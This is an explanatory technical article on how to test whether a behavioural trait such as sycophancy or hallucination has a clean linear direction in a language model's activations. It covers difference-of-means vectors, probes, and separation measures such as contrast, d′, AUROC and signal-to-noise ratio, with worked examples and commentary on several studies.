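# How to judge whether a behavioural trait has a clean linear direction in a language model's activations

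## How a trait direction is extracted and what "clean" means

A trait direction is a vector, computed from a language model's activations, that researchers take to represent a behavioural trait such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make up facts. Researchers also call it a persona vector, a trait vector or a steering vector, and use it mainly for monitoring and steering. Monitoring means measuring how far the activations extend along the direction while the model runs, and treating the result as a sign of the trait. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken the trait in the model's output.

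Researchers usually compute a trait direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. This yields a vector even when the two sets differ only by chance, so researchers need to check the direction before relying on it. The most convincing check is to steer the model with it and grade what the model writes, but this requires new generation and grading. Metrics computed from saved activations take less work and can serve as a first check.

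### Activations and the residual stream

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a fixed-length list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then converts the last list into a probability for every possible next token. The lists that the layers output are the model's activations. In current models, a list often holds more than 1,000 numbers (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, so we can measure distances and directions between activations. Each layer has its own activation space.

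Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list separately. Neither block replaces the list. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each block computes a vector from the current list and adds that vector to it:

- after attention: *x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x* and the lists of earlier tokens)
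- after the feed-forward block: *x*″ = *x*′ + FeedForward(*x*′)

The running sum is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by components in different layers. Steering fits this design well because it only adds another term to the sum. Its effects are harder to predict because every later layer takes the altered sum as input, and most of those layers are nonlinear.

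Each activation belongs to one layer and one token. A 100-token reply from a 28-layer model produces 2,800 vectors, and anyone who wants a single direction for a trait has to decide which to use.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property a researcher might want to measure or change, from the gender of a noun to dishonesty. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the present wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The idea goes back to work on word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". That early evidence was weaker than this famous example suggests, because GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy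 on one set of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger set.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak form covers only some. Lee and colleagues collect several counterexamples to the strong form. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network (an older design) stored the position of a token in nested shells. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those it covers. Lee and colleagues propose to drop both forms and make one claim at a time. The researcher names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, and then tests whether a linear function of the activations predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. On this view, "sycophancy is linear" has to be narrowed to a claim like "sycophancy, as these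 400 responses define it, is linear at layer 15 of this model" before anyone can test it.

Whether a feature appears to have a linear direction can depend on how it is defined. In a 2023 experiment that the survey recounts, Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. When they used a linear function of its activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone, accuracy was only 62% to 75%. When they instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The low score came from the choice of labels, not from the network storing the board in a non-linear way. The same problem can arise with a behavioural trait, because its definition comes from a researcher's written description, which may not match any distinction the model makes.

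### Extracting a direction, step by step

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that needs only the name of a trait and a description of it in ordinary language. Its main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used a procedure of the same kind on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their counts are specific to their study, but they make the steps concrete:

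1. The researchers chose a trait and its opposite, for example empathy and the lack of it.
2. Claude Haiku 3.5, a second language model, wrote five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one pair the positive prompt asked for deep understanding and compassion, and the negative prompt for detachment and attention to facts alone.
3. Claude Haiku also wrote 40 questions that give the trait room to appear, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.
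4. Llama answered every question under every system prompt, which gave 2 × 5 × 40 = 400 responses. The researchers stored the activations from each.
5. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The researchers kept responses to positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to negative prompts that scored below 50.
6. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, which left one vector per response at each layer.
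7. At each layer they took the mean of the positive activations (those from the responses that showed the trait) and subtracted the mean of the negative activations (those from the responses that did not).

The result of the last step is the difference of means, *v* = *m*₊ − *m*₋, with one such vector for every layer.

If both sides use the same 40 questions, the questions contribute roughly equally to the two mean activations, and subtracting one mean from the other removes that contribution. Filtering each response separately can upset this balance, because it may leave more answers about grief on one side and more about office work on the other. Some of that difference in topic then ends up in the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts a direction for altruism among others, keeps a question under a given pair of prompts only when both answers pass the filter, so the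 questions on the two sides still match.

The filter exists because a model does not always follow the system prompt. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports a larger run with 240 questions and 2,400 responses per trait, again with a cut at 50. If fewer than five responses on either side passed the filter, the procedure used the unfiltered set. This happened only for "evil", presumably because the model refused to act out the trait. Many of the "positive" responses may then not show the trait at all, and the vector reflects the difference between two kinds of instruction more than a difference in behaviour. A cut at 50 is also lenient, because responses scoring 51 and 49 can both be kept, on opposite sides, though they may be hard to tell apart.

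In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a coarser filter for a related purpose. They extracted vectors for 275 roles, such as jester or oracle, from 1,200 responses per role, and a judge sorted each response into full role-play, partial role-play or none. They made separate vectors for full and partial role-play, which a single threshold would have mixed, wherever at least ten responses were available.

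Papers also differ in which tokens they use to extract a vector. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each vector, from the average over the prompt, the average over the response and the last token of the prompt, and uses the response average in its experiments. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, also used response averages because these gave a stronger signal than prompt tokens. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) takes the last token of each example. A vector can also be applied at a different token from those used to extract it. Karny and colleagues took their vectors from responses and applied them to the final token of a system prompt, before the model had written anything. This has some support, since Anthropic found that activity along a persona vector before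 the response begins predicts how strongly the response will show the trait.

Finally, the researcher has to choose a layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer for most of their analyses. One study in Lee and colleagues' survey, which covered sycophancy, hallucination, refusal and three other behaviours, found that layer 15 of 28 worked best for both reading a feature and steering with it. Researchers don't yet know why the middle layers do better. The theoretical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, but experiments tend to find less of it there.

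### The linear probe as an alternative

The main alternative to the difference of means is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a tool for comparing the layers of a network. In its commonest form, logistic regression, the probe has one weight for each dimension, collected in a vector *w*, and a constant *b*. It assigns to an activation *a* the probability

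*p*(trait present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*a* + *b*)))

and the fitting procedure adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities agree as well as possible with the known labels. The vector *w* can then serve as the trait direction.

The two methods can give quite different directions from the same activations. The difference of means depends only on the two centres, while the probe also depends on the spread of examples around them. So the probe gives little weight to a dimension in which individual examples vary widely, even if the centres are far apart.

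A difference of means and a probe also differ in a deeper way, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out formally. A difference of means is the displacement from one group's centre to the other's, while a probe is a rule that turns an activation into a number. Multiplying the first coordinate of every activation by ten makes the first entry of the difference of means ten times larger, but the probe's first weight must become ten times smaller to keep its predictions the same. In general, if an invertible matrix *A* transforms the activations, the displacement *v* becomes *Av* and the probe's weight vector *w* becomes *A*⁻ᵀ*w*. Both are lists of *d* numbers, but treating one as the other requires choosing how to measure distance in the activation space.

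In practice, researchers often use them interchangeably. The open-source toolkit *traitinterp*, by ewernn, accepts either as a trait vector. For monitoring, it takes the dot product of the activation with the vector, *a*·*v*. For steering, it replaces *a* with *a* + *cv*, where the coefficient *c* sets the strength. This is convenient and may work well, but researchers often steer with a vector chosen because it separates examples, before anyone has tested whether it steers.

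### Three meanings of "clean"

People who call a trait direction clean may have any of three properties in mind.

A direction is clean in one sense if it separates the positive activations from the negative ones, so that their projections onto it form two groups with little overlap. An activation's projection is its dot product with the direction scaled to length one. The overlap depends on the spread within each group as well as the distance between them, and activations vary for many reasons unrelated to the trait. In ordinary chat responses, Lu and colleagues found that the dimensions along which their roles differ accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. They suppose that much of the rest comes from content and syntax.

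"Clean" can also mean pure, where the direction reflects the trait and nothing else. Braun discusses this as disentanglement, where changing one feature leaves the others unchanged, and cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Separation does not guarantee purity, because if a prompt that asks for flattery also produces longer answers, a direction that measured only length could separate the two groups perfectly.

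The last property is sufficiency: one direction is enough to describe the trait. Yao and colleagues stress that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional and may occupy a plane or a larger subspace. The circle of weekdays, for example, needs two dimensions. Whether sycophancy also needs more than one is an empirical question. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions to capture 70% of the variance among their role vectors, but that figure describes the variety of characters a model can play, not the number of dimensions any one trait needs.

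A direction can separate positive from negative activations perfectly without being sufficient to describe the trait. Suppose the negative activations are at (0, 0) and the trait takes two equally common forms, with activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5). All positive activations project to about 0.71 along this direction and all negative ones to 0, so the separation is perfect. But the direction describes neither form of the trait, and steering along it would push the model towards a blend of the two, which may not correspond to anything in the original responses.

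The three cheap diagnostics bear directly only on separation:

- Contrast is the mean projection of the positive activations minus the mean projection of the negative ones.
- The vector norm is the length of the trait direction before any rescaling.
- Probe training accuracy is the share of examples that a linear classifier labels correctly among those used to fit it.

These measures all depend only on the activations and their labels. They cannot establish purity, because a difference in tone or length that always accompanies the trait raises them just as the trait would. They cannot establish sufficiency either, because a trait with several forms may still score well, as in the example above. They also involve no intervention on the model. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the claim that a feature can be read from a representation and the claim that the model uses that representation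 to produce its output. Probes support only the first claim. Supporting the second requires changing the activations and observing what the model then does.

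## Contrast between positive and negative projections

Let *u* = *v*/‖*v*‖ be the trait direction divided by its norm, so that an activation *a* has the projection *a*·*u*. The contrast, or difference between the two classes' average projections, is then

*C* = mean(*a*₊·*u*) − mean(*a*₋·*u*)

Averaging the projections gives the same result as projecting the averages, so we can also write *C* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋)·*u*, where *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the two mean activations. The contrast is 8 whether the average projections are 12 and 4 or 3 and −5. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a negative projection does not by itself mean that the model is showing the opposite of the trait.

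### When contrast equals the vector norm

Suppose the trait direction is the difference of means, and a researcher measures its contrast on the same activations that produced it. Then *m*₊ − *m*₋ is *v* itself, and

*C* = *v*·*u* = (*v*·*v*)/‖*v*‖ = ‖*v*‖²/‖*v*‖ = ‖*v*‖

The contrast, which is the difference between the two mean projections, equals the norm of the difference-of-means vector before it is scaled to length one. For example, if the mean activations are (7, 1) and (1, −7), the difference of means is (6, 8), which has length 10. Scaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). The two means project to 5 and −5 along this direction, so the contrast is also 10.

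A researcher who reports a high contrast and a high norm as two signs of a clean direction is therefore counting the same evidence twice. The identity also makes training contrast a length, so it can never be negative, and even random labels would give a contrast above zero.

The identity can be used to check code. If the contrast for a difference-of-means vector *v* on its own training data doesn't equal ‖*v*‖, the two calculations are inconsistent. The code may have computed the vector from response averages but the projections from the last token, or filtered the responses for only one of the calculations. It may also have projected onto *v* instead of the unit vector *u*, which gives a contrast of ‖*v*‖², so a vector of length 10 would have a contrast of 100.

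The identity does not hold for the direction of a logistic probe. If *θ* is the angle between the probe's weight vector and the difference of means, the contrast along the probe direction is ‖*v*‖ cos *θ*, which is smaller than ‖*v*‖ unless the two directions coincide. The probe direction can still separate the classes better. For example, let the difference of means be (6, 2), and let activations within each class be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. The contrast along the difference of means is 6.3, but the classes overlap so much in the first dimension that the best cut-off labels only about 71% of activations correctly. With enough data, a logistic probe would put nearly all its weight on the second dimension. The contrast along its direction is only 2.1, but the best cut-off labels about 98% of activations correctly.

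The length of the probe's weight vector can't replace the norm either, because probe weights shrink when the activations are scaled up.

The identity also fails on held-out data. Let *v*′ be the difference of means in a fresh set of examples. The contrast of the original direction on those examples is *v*′·*u*, or ‖*v*′‖ times the cosine of the angle between *v*′ and *v*. It is usually lower than the training contrast, because chance differences in the training examples lengthen *v* and do not recur in new data. It can also be negative, if the new examples differ in the opposite direction. A direction can therefore fail a test of held-out contrast, which provides information that the norm does not.

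### Why contrast needs a measure of spread

A contrast of 8 could be large or small, because activations have no natural unit and their size varies between models and between layers of the same model. To judge how well the two classes separate, we have to compare the contrast with the spread of the projections within each class.

Suppose two traits each have a contrast of 8 and, within each trait, the projections of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 for the first trait, its class averages are four standard deviations apart and the two groups hardly overlap. If it is 8 for the second trait, the averages are only one standard deviation apart and most of the two groups overlap. Both traits still have the same contrast, and the same norm if the direction is a difference of means.

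The standardised contrast, or *d*′ ("dee-prime"), takes the spread into account:

*d*′ = |mean(*P*₊) − mean(*P*₋)| / √(½(var(*P*₊) + var(*P*₋)))

Here *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the projections of the positive and negative activations. The numerator is the absolute value of the contrast, and the denominator is the pooled standard deviation. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. The trait with a standard deviation of 2 has *d*′ = 4, and the other has *d*′ = 1. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves both values unchanged, because the contrast and the standard deviation grow by the same factor.

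This makes *d*′ better suited than raw contrast to comparing layers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used it to choose where to steer three models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B), calculating it for five behaviours at each of 22 layers. This required no further runs of the model, because they used the same activations to calculate *d*′ as to build the vector. That also makes *d*′ a training score, so chance differences between the classes raise it, as they raise the norm.

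*d*′ depends only on the two averages and the two variances, so it can mislead when the projections have an unusual distribution. One extreme activation can inflate the variance and lower *d*′ without changing how well the rest separate. Unequal spread can also make *d*′ understate the separation. For example, if the contrast is 8 and the standard deviation is 1 for the negative projections and 7 for the positive ones, the pooled standard deviation is 5 and *d*′ is 1.6. With equal spreads, that would correspond to a best accuracy of 79%, but here a cut-off just above the negative group labels about 89% correctly. This pattern is plausible for a behavioural trait such as flattery, since the degree of flattery may vary widely among responses that show it, but not among those that lack it.

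The absolute value in the formula removes the sign of the contrast. This is harmless when a difference-of-means direction is evaluated on its own training data, where the contrast is never negative. But on held-out data, a direction that ranks the classes in reverse order would get the same *d*′ as one that ranks them correctly, so the sign needs a separate check.

### Other measures of separation

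AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive activation has a higher projection than a randomly chosen negative one. The curve plots the share of positive activations that project above each possible cut-off against the share of negative activations that do. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means that the projections are no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the negative activations tend to project higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the projections, so once every positive activation ranks above every negative one, widening the gap between them has no further effect.

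The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference, at any value *s*, between the share of negative projections at or below *s* and the share of positive projections at or below *s*. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for complete separation. It depends on the distributions only at the point where they differ most, and it has no sign, so it doesn't show which class has the higher projections. If the classes are equal in size and the positive projections are the higher ones, the best accuracy a single cut-off can reach is (1 + KS)/2. This differs from probe training accuracy, because the cut-off applies to projections on one given line, while a probe's direction is fitted using all the dimensions.

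The overlap coefficient is the area under both distribution curves. It is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Researchers estimate the curves from a finite number of projections, so the result depends partly on how much the estimation method smooths them. Like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the coefficient does not show which distribution is higher, or how far apart the two are once they no longer overlap.

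For the two example traits, these measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 8 | 8 |
| *d*′ | 4 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Best accuracy with one cut-off | 98% | 69% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.05 | 0.62 |

If the positive and negative projections are normally distributed with equal spreads, every row below the contrast can be calculated from *d*′. AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2) and the best accuracy is Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 2Φ(*d*′/2) − 1, and the overlap coefficient is one minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

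The measures differ most when separation is complete. Suppose the negative projections are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the positive ones are spread evenly between 2 and 4 for one trait and between 9 and 11 for another. Both traits have an AUROC of 1, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 1 and an overlap coefficient of 0, but *d*′ is about 5 for the first and 17 for the second. Braun preferred *d*′ for this reason. Whether the extra distance is useful depends on the purpose. It adds little to a monitor that sorts every example correctly, beyond some tolerance for less typical text.

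### Signal-to-noise ratio

The measures above use only the projections. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead compares the vector norm with the spread of the activations in every dimension. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* defines it as

SNR = ‖*v*‖² / (Tr(Σ₊) + Tr(Σ₋))

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The trace Tr adds up the variances of all the dimensions. SNR therefore counts scatter at right angles to the trait direction, even though such scatter cannot blur the projections.

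This makes SNR values look very small beside values of *d*′. Suppose the activations have *D* dimensions, with independent noise of the same variance *σ*² in each. The total variance in each class is *Dσ*², so SNR = ‖*v*‖²/(2*Dσ*²). The standard deviation along any direction is *σ*, so *d*′ = ‖*v*‖/*σ*. Combining the two gives

SNR = *d*′²/(2*D*)

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the well-separated trait with *d*′ = 4 has an SNR of 16/8,192, or about 0.002, and the trait with *d*′ = 1 has an SNR of about 0.0001. An SNR of 1 would require a *d*′ of about 90. Separation can therefore be almost perfect even when the SNR is far below 1, and SNR values are not directly comparable with *d*′ values.

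Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. In general, SNR = *f* *d*′²/2, where *f* is the share of the total within-class variance that lies along the trait direction. In the equal-noise case, *f* = 1/*D*. Because *f* varies from trait to trait, SNR and *d*′ can rank traits differently. A trait with *d*′ = 2 and 5% of the variance along its direction has an SNR of 0.1. A trait with *d*′ = 4 and 0.5% of the variance along its direction separates much better but has an SNR of only 0.04.

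*Signatures of Steerability* also uses manifold capacity, which depends on the shape of the two clouds of activations as well as their centres and spread. The procedure projects both clouds onto randomly chosen sets of dimensions and finds the smallest number of dimensions, *N*, at which a linear boundary can still separate them with high probability. The capacity is 2/*N*, so an *N* of 20 gives a capacity of 0.1. Manifold capacity takes more computation than SNR or *d*′. It also doesn't use the trait direction, so a high value would show that some direction separates the classes, but not that the difference of means is a good one.

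### How the measures agreed in Braun's study

In a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, Braun compared several of these measures on 36 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. The questions came from evaluations that other researchers had generated with language models, and covered subjects such as political views, religious belief and willingness to manipulate people. Each question had two possible answers, either "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B", and one of them matched the behaviour. In the set on short-sighted choices, for example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars is the matching answer.

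Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Braun gave the model each question twice, once with the matching answer filled in and once with the other answer, and recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13. The two inputs differed only in that token. Braun computed the difference of means from 250 pairs for each behaviour and used 500 pairs to examine how well the activations separated.

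To test steering, Braun added the vector to the model's activations on 500 other questions and measured how much this changed the gap between the two answers' logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Braun recorded the average change and the share of questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way. To rank the behaviours, Braun also steered with multiples of the vector from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the gap rose as the multiple increased.

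Unlike in the persona-vector procedure, the model writes nothing when Braun extracts the vector, and the behaviour appears only in a single token that Braun supplied. The separation scores measure how differently the model represents two given answers, which may not match how its activations differ when it flatters someone over several paragraphs. In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) list the use of a single model and the multiple-choice format as limitations.

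The wording of the prompts also affected the direction. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A contrast or *d*′ measured for a behaviour therefore applies only to the way the behaviour was elicited. The separation results below come from the plain prompts with a filled-in answer.

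#### The scale on Braun's graphs

Braun plotted the activations on a scale that hides differences in contrast. The position of an activation *a* is

*κ* = 2(*a* − *m*)·*v*/‖*v*‖²

where *m* is the midpoint between the two means. The average negative activation is always at −1 and the average positive one at +1, so the contrast is 2 for every behaviour. Only the spread can vary. Hundia and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a standard deviation of 0.65 on this scale, which gives a *d*′ of 2/0.65, or about 3.1.

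The value of *d*′ is the same on either scale, but a standard deviation of *σ* in the original units becomes 2*σ*/‖*v*‖ on Braun's scale. The two example traits with a contrast of 8 would have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 there. A trait with an original contrast of 2 and standard deviation of 2 would look exactly like the trait with an original contrast of 8 and standard deviation of 8 on Braun's scale. Braun describes the least steerable behaviours as having larger variance along this line, but wide curves on this scale can come from either a short vector or widely scattered activations. The reader needs the original contrast or the norm to tell which.

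#### Agreement on the same direction

Across the 36 behaviours, Braun found that *d*′ correlated strongly with AUROC, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the overlap coefficient. This supports using *d*′ as a summary, but it is weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be, because all four are calculated from the same projections. If the positive and negative projections were normally distributed with equal spread, the four measures would rank the behaviours identically. Braun notes that the two distributions had similar shapes, so we should expect strong agreement. The agreement suggests that outliers and unequal spreads did not distort *d*′ much in these data. Projections of longer responses may be less regular.

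#### Agreement between different directions

Braun also calculated *d*′ along two directions fitted to separate the classes: the weight vector of a logistic probe and the direction found by linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA finds the direction with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. This direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*, where Σ is the pooled within-class covariance matrix. If the activations scatter equally in all directions, it is the same as the difference-of-means direction. Otherwise LDA gives less weight to dimensions with more scatter, much as the probe did in the two-dimensional example.

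Behaviours with a high *d*′ along the difference of means tended to have a high *d*′ along the probe direction, and the probe and LDA values also correlated. The correlation between the difference of means and LDA was not statistically significant. Braun's discussion nevertheless presents both the probe and LDA directions as agreeing with the difference of means, which overstates the LDA result.

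The number of examples may explain part of this. Braun fitted each direction to 500 positive and 500 negative activations in 4,096 dimensions. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a fitted direction can usually separate even arbitrary labels. Unsurprisingly, the classes barely overlapped along either fitted direction, even for behaviours that overlapped heavily along the difference of means. LDA also has to invert a covariance matrix, which has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Software has to use an approximation, and the resulting *d*′ may partly reflect which one it uses. Repeating the comparison on held-out activations would show how much of the disagreement comes from overfitting rather than the geometry of the behaviours.

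#### Agreement with the pairs

Braun and colleagues found that *d*′ also correlated with directional agreement, the mean cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the trait direction. This comparison is more informative than the one with AUROC because directional agreement depends on how positive and negative activations are paired. Shuffling the pairs would change directional agreement but not the difference of means or *d*′.

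Directional agreement can therefore be high when *d*′ is low. Suppose switching to the trait answer shifts the activation by the same vector for every question, but activations for different questions lie far apart along that vector. Directional agreement is then 1, while *d*′ may be 1 or lower because the variation between questions makes the two classes overlap. A monitor with one fixed cut-off would perform badly in this case.

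A trait can also have a high *d*′ but low directional agreement. With equal, independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, a trait with *d*′ = 4 would have a directional agreement of only about 0.04, because most of each pair's difference would be noise at right angles to the trait direction. Answer letters can have a similar but milder effect. *Signatures of Steerability* randomly assigns "A" or "B" to the positive answer, so the difference between the two letters points in opposite directions in different pairs. This difference largely cancels in the average, so it has little effect on *d*′. But it remains in every individual pair, which lowers directional agreement, and it adds to the total variance, which lowers SNR.

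## What the length of the vector shows

The norm of a difference-of-means vector equals the contrast on the training data. It depends on how far apart the two activations in each pair are and how well the pairs agree on a direction. It also depends on how many examples the researcher averaged and how large activations are at the chosen layer, neither of which is related to the trait.

### Length and agreement

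Suppose the examples come in *n* pairs, such as two answers to the same question, and let Δᵢ be the positive activation minus the negative one in pair *i*. The trait direction *v* is the mean of these differences. Its norm is its dot product with the unit vector *u* = *v*/‖*v*‖, and we can work out that dot product pair by pair:

‖*v*‖ = mean(Δᵢ·*u*) = mean(‖Δᵢ‖ cos *θ*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ᵢ is the angle between Δᵢ and *v*. The norm is therefore the average, over all pairs, of each difference's length times its cosine with the trait direction. For example, the differences (8, 6) and (8, −6) both have length 10. Their second components cancel, so their mean is (8, 0), which has length 8. Each difference has a cosine of 0.8 with that mean, and 10 × 0.8 = 8.

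A short vector can mean either that the differences between paired activations are small or that they point in different directions, and the norm alone doesn't show which. A norm of 2 could come from pairs that all differ by 2 in the same direction, or from pairs that differ by 10 with an average cosine of 0.2 to the mean vector. The trait changes the activations slightly but consistently in the first case, and a lot but inconsistently in the second.

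Directional agreement measures how closely the pairs' difference vectors point the same way. It is the mean cosine between each difference vector and the average of them all. If the difference vectors have similar lengths, the norm of their average is roughly their average length times the directional agreement. Dividing the average length by the norm then gives roughly one over the directional agreement. This ratio is never below 1, because no cosine exceeds 1.

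This split between length and agreement depends on how the examples are paired. Suppose the positive activations are at (2, 10) and (2, −10) and the negative ones are at (0, 10) and (0, −10). If we pair each positive activation with its nearest negative one, both differences are (2, 0), with length 2 and an agreement of 1. If we swap the partners, the differences are (2, 20) and (2, −20), with length 20.1 and an agreement of about 0.1. The mean difference is (2, 0), with norm 2, in both cases. Directional agreement is therefore hard to interpret when the examples have no natural partners, as when a researcher filters each response separately.

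### Which lengths separated steerable behaviours

Braun measured the lengths of 500 pair differences for each of the 36 behaviours and plotted them in three ways.

The raw lengths of the differences formed a single, roughly symmetric hump for every behaviour. More steerable behaviours tended to have longer and more variable differences, although Braun's discussion describes the lengths as similar across behaviours. Dividing each length by the vector norm separated the behaviours much more clearly, with an average ratio near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least. When Braun instead divided each length by the behaviour's average length, the distributions nearly coincided, so relative spread did not distinguish steerable behaviours from unsteerable ones.

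The vectors in this study were therefore short mainly because the pair differences pointed in different directions. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a directional agreement of about 0.5, and a ratio of 4 to about 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair difference was about 60 degrees away from the behaviour's vector.

Braun concludes that a single direction approximates the less steerable behaviours poorly. But the vector's length may also have affected the steering results directly, because Braun steered with unscaled vectors and used the same multiples for every behaviour. Behaviours with longer vectors therefore received a larger push, which may account for some of the apparent link between disagreement and low steerability. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would test this.

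### How sampling noise lengthens the vector

A researcher who averages a limited number of examples gets each class mean slightly wrong. These errors have random directions, but they don't cancel in the norm, because the norm sums squared entries, which are never negative. In thousands of dimensions, many tiny errors can add up to a long vector.

Let *δ* be the true difference, the one we would get from unlimited examples. With *n* independent examples in each class, the expected squared norm is

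E‖*v*‖² = ‖*δ*‖² + *T*/*n*

where *T* is the total variance of both classes, summed over all dimensions. The second term is pure noise, and it is present even if the two classes don't differ at all.

The table applies this to a model with 4,096 dimensions. The figures are calculations, not measurements from a real model. The noise is assumed to be independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in every dimension, so *T* is 8,192.

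| | 100 examples per class | 1,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Norm with no true difference | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Norm with a true difference of 4 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| Cosine between the estimated and true directions | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| *d*′ on the training data | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| *d*′ on held-out data | 1.6 | 3.3 |

With 100 examples per class, the vector for a trait that makes no difference to the activations has a norm of 9.1, almost as large as the 9.9 for a trait with a true difference of 4. The larger sample gives a shorter vector that is much closer to the true direction. Training scores can be badly misleading, because the vector from 100 examples per class has a higher *d*′ on its own training data than the vector from the larger sample, but a lower *d*′ on held-out data.

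Noise inflates SNR in the same way. Dividing the expected squared norm by *T* gives the true SNR plus 1/*n*, so comparing traits with different sample sizes can rank them in the wrong order. The real trait in this example has a true SNR of 0.002, and its estimated SNR with 1,000 examples would be about 0.003. A nonexistent trait with only 100 examples would have a higher estimated SNR, about 0.01.

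One simple remedy is to subtract *T*/*n* from the squared norm, which gives an estimate of the true squared difference, though the result can be negative if there is little or no difference. Another is to shuffle the positive and negative labels many times, recompute the norm each time, and see how far the real norm exceeds the shuffled ones.

Directional agreement is also above zero for pure noise, because each pair contributes to the vector we compare it with. For *n* pairs of noise, it is about 1/√*n*, or 0.1 for 100 pairs. With Braun's 500 pairs, noise alone would give a directional agreement of about 0.04 and a ratio of length to norm of about 22. A ratio of 4 or 5 is therefore poor compared with the best behaviours but far better than chance.

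#### When the examples are not independent

The formula for the squared norm requires independent examples, but not equal noise in every dimension. Two common features of trait datasets violate independence, and they have opposite effects.

Matching examples by question reduces the noise, because most of the question's effect on the activations cancels in the subtraction. The relevant variance is then the variance of the differences within pairs, which can be much smaller than *T*.

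The persona-vector procedure may collect 200 responses per side, but they come from only five system prompts. If one of those prompts produces longer answers, asking more questions with that prompt will not average out the difference in length. For errors of this kind, the effective sample size is closer to 5 than to 200.

#### A test with a known true direction

Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses artificial activations with a chosen true direction. Each activation is a multiple of that direction plus a random combination of other directions, only some of which are active at a time. The multiple has a different distribution in each of the two classes. The experiment then computes the difference between the class means and compares it with the true direction.

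SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, compared with 0.90 for directional agreement and only 0.43 for manifold capacity. SNR correlated more weakly with the number of active noise directions (−0.33) and almost not at all with how much the directions overlapped.

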